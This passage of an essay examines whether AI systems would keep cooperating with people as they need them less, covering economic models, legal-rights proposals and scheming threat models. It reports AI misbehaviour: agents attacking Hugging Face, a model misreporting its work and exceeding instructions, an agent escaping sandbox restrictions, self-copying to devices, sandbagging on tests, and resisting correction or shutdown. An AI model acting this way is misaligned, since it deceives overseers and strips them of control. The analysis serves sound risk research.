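An AI model on strike would need electricity and computers, which its owner usually pays for, whereas human strikers can live on savings or a union fund. During the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a large share of their runs ended at once around the start of 12 July, and by that morning all the main coordinators METR had identified were gone. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because the attack had turned up little of use, and the company cut the agents off the next day.

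Grace argues that this kind of dependence would hold back even a very capable AI. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while a person of average ability today can order drinks from across an ocean. The person today can do more because they live in a society that has accumulated knowledge and tools, and because they have a job, an income and rights within it. An AI system may have the knowledge, but people decide whether it gets the tools, job, income and rights.

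Grace expects the money from an AI system's work to keep going to its owner, so the system wouldn't build up its own resources through wages, the obvious way to do it. But she notes that a system could gain some influence by slipping its own aims into its work. For example, a model might write advertisements that sell the product and also push readers slightly towards something the model favours.

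AI agents can already handle money. According to Lynch and colleagues, an agent in Anthropic's Project Vend runs a profitable shop inside an office. The agent can't own the profit, though, because it is software. American law lets software make a binding contract without anyone reviewing it, but the contract binds the person or company using the software.

A company could give an agent a payment card and let it hire couriers or programmers. The agent would have real authority over the money until the company cancelled the card. It might also gain supporters, since people who earn their living from its orders would want it kept running. It could ask one of them to hold some money for it, but it could not sue if that person kept the money. Proposed legal rights for AI systems would change that.

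It is also possible to get resources without a legal right to them. The Mamluks were property too, but they already had horses and weapons when they killed the sultan. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be computers that its owner doesn't control. Anthropic has described experiments suggesting that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as televisions. A small model on a television would have few resources and would still depend on the device having power, but the model's owner could no longer be sure of deleting every copy.

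### OpenAI's veto over GPT-6.1 Astra

Owners can still stop a model they don't trust. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its instructions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

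OpenAI gave up something valuable when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had built to handle harder work with less human help. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. The model had no say in the decision. It had no customers to appeal to and no money, and OpenAI had other models to sell.

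The company had used the same power a few days earlier. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended much of the work on its most powerful models until it had better safeguards. It stopped the run soon enough in this case, but software that can send thousands of messages a day can do a lot in two and a half hours.

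A veto is easiest to use before release. Nobody had yet built a business on GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas OpenAI gave customers six months' notice before retiring GPT-5. Withdrawing a dangerous model overnight would be much harder if hospitals and banks were running on it, because their complaints would in effect protect it, even if the model did nothing to resist.

The veto also depends on someone noticing a reason to use it. OpenAI shelved the model because testers could see that its account of its work didn't match what it had done. A Schemer of the kind Cotra describes would make the two match whenever anyone was likely to compare them, so testing would give OpenAI no reason to use its veto.

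## What happens to the arrangement when AI needs people less

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because the model depended on the company, which could manage without it. But people's need for AI will probably grow as they hand over more work. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, the researcher Paul Christiano imagined delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. He thought people would eventually be unable to undo this because they would have no alternative and the AI systems could stop them.

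Being needed doesn't by itself let someone set the terms. A town that can't do without its flood engineer can still employ her on ordinary pay, because she needs the pay. If she could grow her own food, build her own house and make her own medicine, the town would need her just as much, but a salary would no longer get her to inspect the embankments.

An AI system whose aims differ from its owner's has a reason to accept the owner's terms if it would otherwise lose the electricity, chips and repairs that people provide. If AI could run the mines, chip factories and power stations by itself, it would no longer have that reason, however badly people needed AI.

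### Mohseni's model

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni uses a mathematical model to study when people would stay as well off as they were before AI if AI didn't care about them at all. He makes no claim about what goes on inside AI systems. He assumes only that they act as if they had goals, and that those goals can differ from the ones their developers intended.

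People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Four quantities decide what happens:

- θ (theta) is AI's independence, the share of its full output that it could produce without human labour, institutions or infrastructure. At 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at 1 it needs nobody.
- x̄ (x-bar) is the share of resources that sustains human labour and institutions. If people get less than this, AI's productivity drops to the fraction θ.
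- x_h is the share that leaves people exactly as well off as before AI. It is less than the whole because AI also makes resources more productive in human hands.
- γ (gamma) is the cost people could impose on AI if the two sides failed to agree, as a fraction of the most that AI could produce.

People's cooperation adds 1 − θ to what AI can produce, so an uncaring AI will never give up more than that share to get it. People must receive at least x̄ to keep working and more than x_h to gain from the deal. Mohseni proves that exchange can therefore leave both sides better off only if θ is less than 1 minus the larger of x̄ and x_h.

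Suppose AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive. In Mohseni's formula, people then need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, so x_h is 0.2. Suppose also that x̄ is 0.3 and that AI with all the resources and full human cooperation would produce 100.

| AI's independence (θ) | AI's output if it takes everything and works alone | AI's output if people get 30% | Shares for people that benefit both sides |
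|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 70 | 30% to just under 80% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 30% to just under 50% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 70 | None |
| 0.8 | 80 | 70 | None |
| 1 | 100 | 70 | None |

Exchange works only while θ is below 0.7. Above that, AI loses more by feeding and housing its human partners than it gains from their work.

This condition doesn't depend on AI's ability. If AI became ten times as capable, every output in the table would be ten times as large and the limit would still be 0.7. A brilliant system that can't repair a power line has as much reason to trade with people as a mediocre one that can't either. So anyone who expects the arrangement to end simply because AI becomes very intelligent has to explain how intelligence would make AI independent.

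At θ = 1, people have nothing to sell and can bargain only by threatening to destroy output. AI would give them the 20 percent they need only if they could destroy more than 20 percent of its potential output. At θ = 0.8, their work is still worth something, so a threat to destroy a little over 10 percent would be enough.

Threats do become weaker as an AI becomes more productive. People who could do 30 units of damage to an AI that produces 100 could destroy 30 percent of its output, but if the AI grew to produce 1,000, the same damage would be only 3 percent. Mohseni doesn't count peace kept by threats as a mutually beneficial relationship, because the AI would do better if people weren't there. It would also have a good reason to disarm them.

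### Agreements that leave people worse off

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have without a deal, and Mohseni points out that this may be worse than what they had before AI. Someone who turns down a job can usually go on living as before, but if people turned down a deal with AI, it might already have outbid them for land and energy.

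Suppose x̄ is only 0.05, because AI needs just a few people and a little infrastructure, and suppose people would lose 80 percent of their pre-AI welfare in a breakdown. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them 5 percent of the resources. By Mohseni's formula, that would leave them with about 35 percent of their pre-AI welfare. They would accept, because refusing would leave them with 20 percent. The result is the same even if AI can produce nothing without them.

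In the earlier example, where x̄ was 0.3, the same hard bargaining would leave people better off than before AI. An AI that has to sustain a large, healthy, educated society can't leave the people in it with very little.

People would also have to avoid undercutting each other. If AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its outside option, much like the nine interchangeable thinkers in the laboratory. Mohseni computes a case in which 5 percent of the population controls the chips and their supply chain. That group stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if AI has no goodwill toward it. Everyone else would be worse off even when θ is 0.5, unless AI cared about them a great deal. He says this gap comes from assuming that the rest of the population bargains less well and would lose more in a conflict. Those assumptions are plausible,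 and under them average welfare could rise while most people became worse off.

### What Mohseni assumes

The limits on exchange are theorems, but the prediction that AI will pass them rests on assumptions. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will become more independent and bargain harder, people will lose more if talks fail, and their threats will hurt AI less. He acknowledges that his model doesn't show any of this.

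To support the assumption about independence, he notes that AI may learn to do all human work and that robots could take over the whole supply chain for computing. He also grants that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI might always depend on people. An AI model that writes excellent software still relies on people's mines and factories, so AI could become very capable long before it becomes independent.

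Mohseni treats AI as a single party for most of the paper. OpenAI's agents showed in July that copies can act together, but models from rival companies might compete for human partners. Competition would raise people's share, though only up to 1 − θ, since no AI will bid more for people's help than that help is worth.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. The condition for a good exchange held in 62 percent of them, but an uncaring AI left people better off than before in only 37 percent. The difference is due to the AI's bargaining power. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely either outcome is.

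Once exchange fails, people keep their old standard of living only if AI cares about them. How much it has to care depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what people would get from that unit. If the premise holds, AI would have to care about almost nothing except people. Where AI was highly independent and the other conditions were also bad for people, the median weight it had to put on human welfare was 0.98 out of 1. When its goals didn't grow with its ability, the median was 0.51. The exact weights depend on how one measures the two sides' welfare. Nobody yet knows whether a fully independent AI's goals would have a limit, and people's prospects under it depend heavily on the answer.

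### Brynjolfsson on staying useful

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson favours keeping people indispensable. He distinguishes AI that replaces workers from AI that lets them do things they couldn't do before. With the second kind, he argues, people keep their bargaining power in both labour markets and politics.

History partly supports his view. An hour of human labour in the United States is worth more than ten times what it was in 1820, largely because machines made workers more productive. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines hired more pilots. About 60 percent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. Their study predates today's AI agents, but whole jobs are still harder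 to automate than the individual tasks in them.

No one person can hold all the knowledge needed to run even a medium-sized business, so it has been spread across many people, and so has power. When a firm records that knowledge in a machine it owns, that power can become concentrated.

Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, companies and governments all have too much incentive to replace workers. He wants to change that, but he doesn't predict that people will remain indispensable. He warns that in a fully automated economy, people who lived on redistributed income would be in a weak position if those who control the technology decided to stop paying. So he and Mohseni largely agree about what happens if AI stops needing people, and differ mainly on how much people can do to prevent it.

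Some economists go further and say that, because of comparative advantage, people will have work even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing earns $1,000 designing drugs or $100 answering customers, while a person can't design drugs but earns $20 an hour answering customers. The owner gives up $900 for each hour of computing spent on customers, and so would rather hire people for that work.

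Comparative advantage implies that people's labour will still have some value, but not that it will support them. Eight hours of the person's work is worth $160. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could run computers earning $500 a day, the computers' owner could outbid the person for them. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage keeps θ below 1, but people need it to stay below 1 − x_h. He notes that the economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs, except in a world where computing competes with people for energy.

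### Salib and Goldstein on rights to trade

If people and AI do have something to exchange, they still need a way to trust each other. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the law could provide one. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that current law pushes people and human-level AI towards conflict. The owner of a partly misaligned system will want to switch it off or retrain it. This gives the system a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act quickly.

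Economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Here it is with invented payoffs:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | People 50, AI 50 | People 0, AI 60 |
| People attack | People 60, AI 0 | People 20, AI 20 |

Each side gets 10 or 20 more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and end up with 20 each, although peace would have given them 50 each.

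Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI system might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court could enforce a bargain of that size, but nobody would be left to enforce an agreement not to destroy each other if one side broke it. If each side expected another 100 from future trade, keeping the peace would be worth 150 to each, and attacking a peaceful partner would still be worth 60 to the attacker.

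With these payoffs, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade helps only if each side trusts the other to want it. Trade also stops helping once its future gains are worth less than 10 to AI, because AI then does better by attacking again. Mohseni objects that these gains approach zero as AI stops needing people. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many suppose, but they say their proposal is "not a panacea". Mohseni reports that they also leave out the most capable AI systems, which might need nothing from people and have little to fear from attacking them.

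They explain why other legal measures would do less. The threat of punishment would barely deter a system that already expects its owner to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would be weak because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. Such a right would also benefit AI at people's expense, whereas a trade benefits both.

An AI system with property would have something to lose, like a minister whom the prince has made rich. But it would also have resources its owner couldn't take away, which today's models lack when they refuse to work. Property rights would give it a reason to trade with people, but they could also help it stop needing to, because it could spend those resources on robots and power stations.

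### Hanson's retirement abroad

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a shared legal system could protect people even after they have nothing to sell. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) compares living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners need their new neighbours to respect property, so that their savings will still buy a comfortable life, but they don't need those neighbours to share their values or want their skills.

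His most persuasive point is that robots would need law among themselves. If the same rules protect a robot's factory and a pensioner's savings, seizing the savings makes the factory less secure. A robot that owned a lot might therefore defend human property to protect its own. People could then live well on a tiny share of a vast economy, even if no robot cared about them.

But legal systems don't always work that way. American courts protected settlers' farms while the government took land from Native Americans, and this didn't make the settlers' titles less secure. Owners have reason to fear the seizure of someone else's property only if they think theirs could be next, and robots could easily make a rule that applied only to humans.

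Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once people couldn't. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on whether that AI cared about them. If AI systems obeyed the law because of how people had built them, that would be a form of alignment, which Hanson hoped to do without. People might do better to secure binding commitments early, while they can still stop AI from becoming independent. Later they would have to negotiate with a stronger party, and today's AI can't credibly promise how its successors will behave.

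To use that power to stop AI, people need to know how capable it is. Mohseni shows that if people halt any AI that seems too capable, every capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, even a well-aligned one that wants to keep working. He therefore recommends measuring how much AI systems still need people, as well as what they can do.

### Barnett on leaving people alone

The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks keeping AI under human control gives it a reason to deceive people. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he supports rights much like those Salib and Goldstein propose. He imagines an AI system of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it can own property, it can openly buy wire and make them. If it stole the wire, it would risk being imprisoned or shut down, which would stop it from making any.

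One reader replied that an AI with property rights would still have a reason to break the law. Owning property would let it make more paperclips, but it might make even more if it could also start a pandemic undetected. Barnett accepts that some systems would still break the law, but expects most to find trade more useful. His example assumes that theft is risky, which is reasonable for a system no more capable than a person but much less so for one that can outwit the police.

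He argues separately that an AI that no longer needs people would also have less reason to harm them, an argument Mohseni takes up. A slave owner prevents slaves from leaving because he needs them, whereas someone who needs nothing from his neighbours can ignore them. If the economy becomes enormous, people's food and housing will cost AI almost nothing.

Mohseni agrees that people keep what they had if AI can get everything it wants without taking any of it. But AI could take people's resources without a war, by outbidding them. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Nobody was hostile to horses, but few owners would keep paying for feed and pasture for animals they no longer needed.

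He also distinguishes people who want only a comfortable life from people who want to be able to correct AI. An AI with modest goals could easily spare the resources to keep the first group happy. The second group might change the AI's goals, so the AI has a reason to resist them even if supporting them takes no resources. The better their corrections work, the more the AI would have to care about people to accept them.

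### Whether a cleverer employee takes more

AI could gain a great deal of influence while people still employed it, long before it became independent. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways this might happen. First, AI is good at pursuing whatever people can measure, so police forces that use it might reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints. Second, training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Like Cotra's Schemers, they would behave well at first, then stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from many systems failing together.

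Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have studied disloyal employees for decades and found nothing like this. They call the employer the principal and the employee the agent. An agent earns an "agency rent" when the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does, as when a builder charges for four days of work that took three. Hanson thinks such losses probably grow in proportion to the value of the work. If an agent's work becomes worth 200 instead of 100 and its rent rises from 10 to 20, the principal keeps 180 instead of 90.

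Hanson adds that economists usually assume agents reason perfectly, and still find modest losses. He asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch hiring people to run the kingdom, and doubts that cleverer candidates would leave the child worse off. Cotra used an eight-year-old heir to suggest the opposite. Hanson's monarch gains from better work by agents whom someone can presumably hold to account, while Cotra's heir may hire a schemer whom nobody can detect.

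In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong (2019) says that agents betray their employers when they can get away with it, so the modest losses depend on institutions that catch and punish disloyal agents. Economists generally take those institutions for granted.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the economic research and asked Christiano what he had meant. He said his story didn't require unusually large agency rents. AI would collect ordinary rents, and the trouble would come later, once these had given it more influence than people had. If an employee bought a gun with her wages and shot her employer, economists wouldn't count the killing as an agency rent, because they study how much an agent takes but not what it does afterwards.

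Modest rents can add up to great influence. Suppose AI systems control $1 for every $100 people own, and their wealth grows by 15 percent a year while people's grows by 5 percent. After 51 years, AI systems would control more wealth than people, although people would be 12 times richer than at the start. Hanson accepts that AI could come to own most capital this way if the law let it save, but he treats that as a different worry from Christiano's. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether it matters that people lose influence while getting richer.

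Carlier and Davidson doubt that existing research can settle how large AI's rents would be. They searched widely and consulted specialists but found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in assumptions can also change a model's results completely. Copying AI is easy, so competition between systems might keep rents low, but harder tasks that people can't check might raise them. After a reader objected that competition could eliminate rents, they changed their claim that AI would inevitably earn some to a claim that it could. Hanson replied that any body of research leaves some combination of assumptions unexplored, and that anyone who thinks AI is different should produce a model that shows it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) agrees with Hanson that the economics is useful, though it takes scheming AI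 seriously.

Carlier and Davidson also thought people would stop using AI if they found they couldn't hold it to its agreements. That seems right for a company with one unreliable system and several alternatives. It is much less convincing for people who rely on Christiano's 100 billion AI employees, because stopping would mean giving up nearly everything those employees produce.

Hanson advised others to look for the closest historical comparisons, however strange. They suggested studying rulers killed by their own guards, as Turanshah was by the Mamluks.
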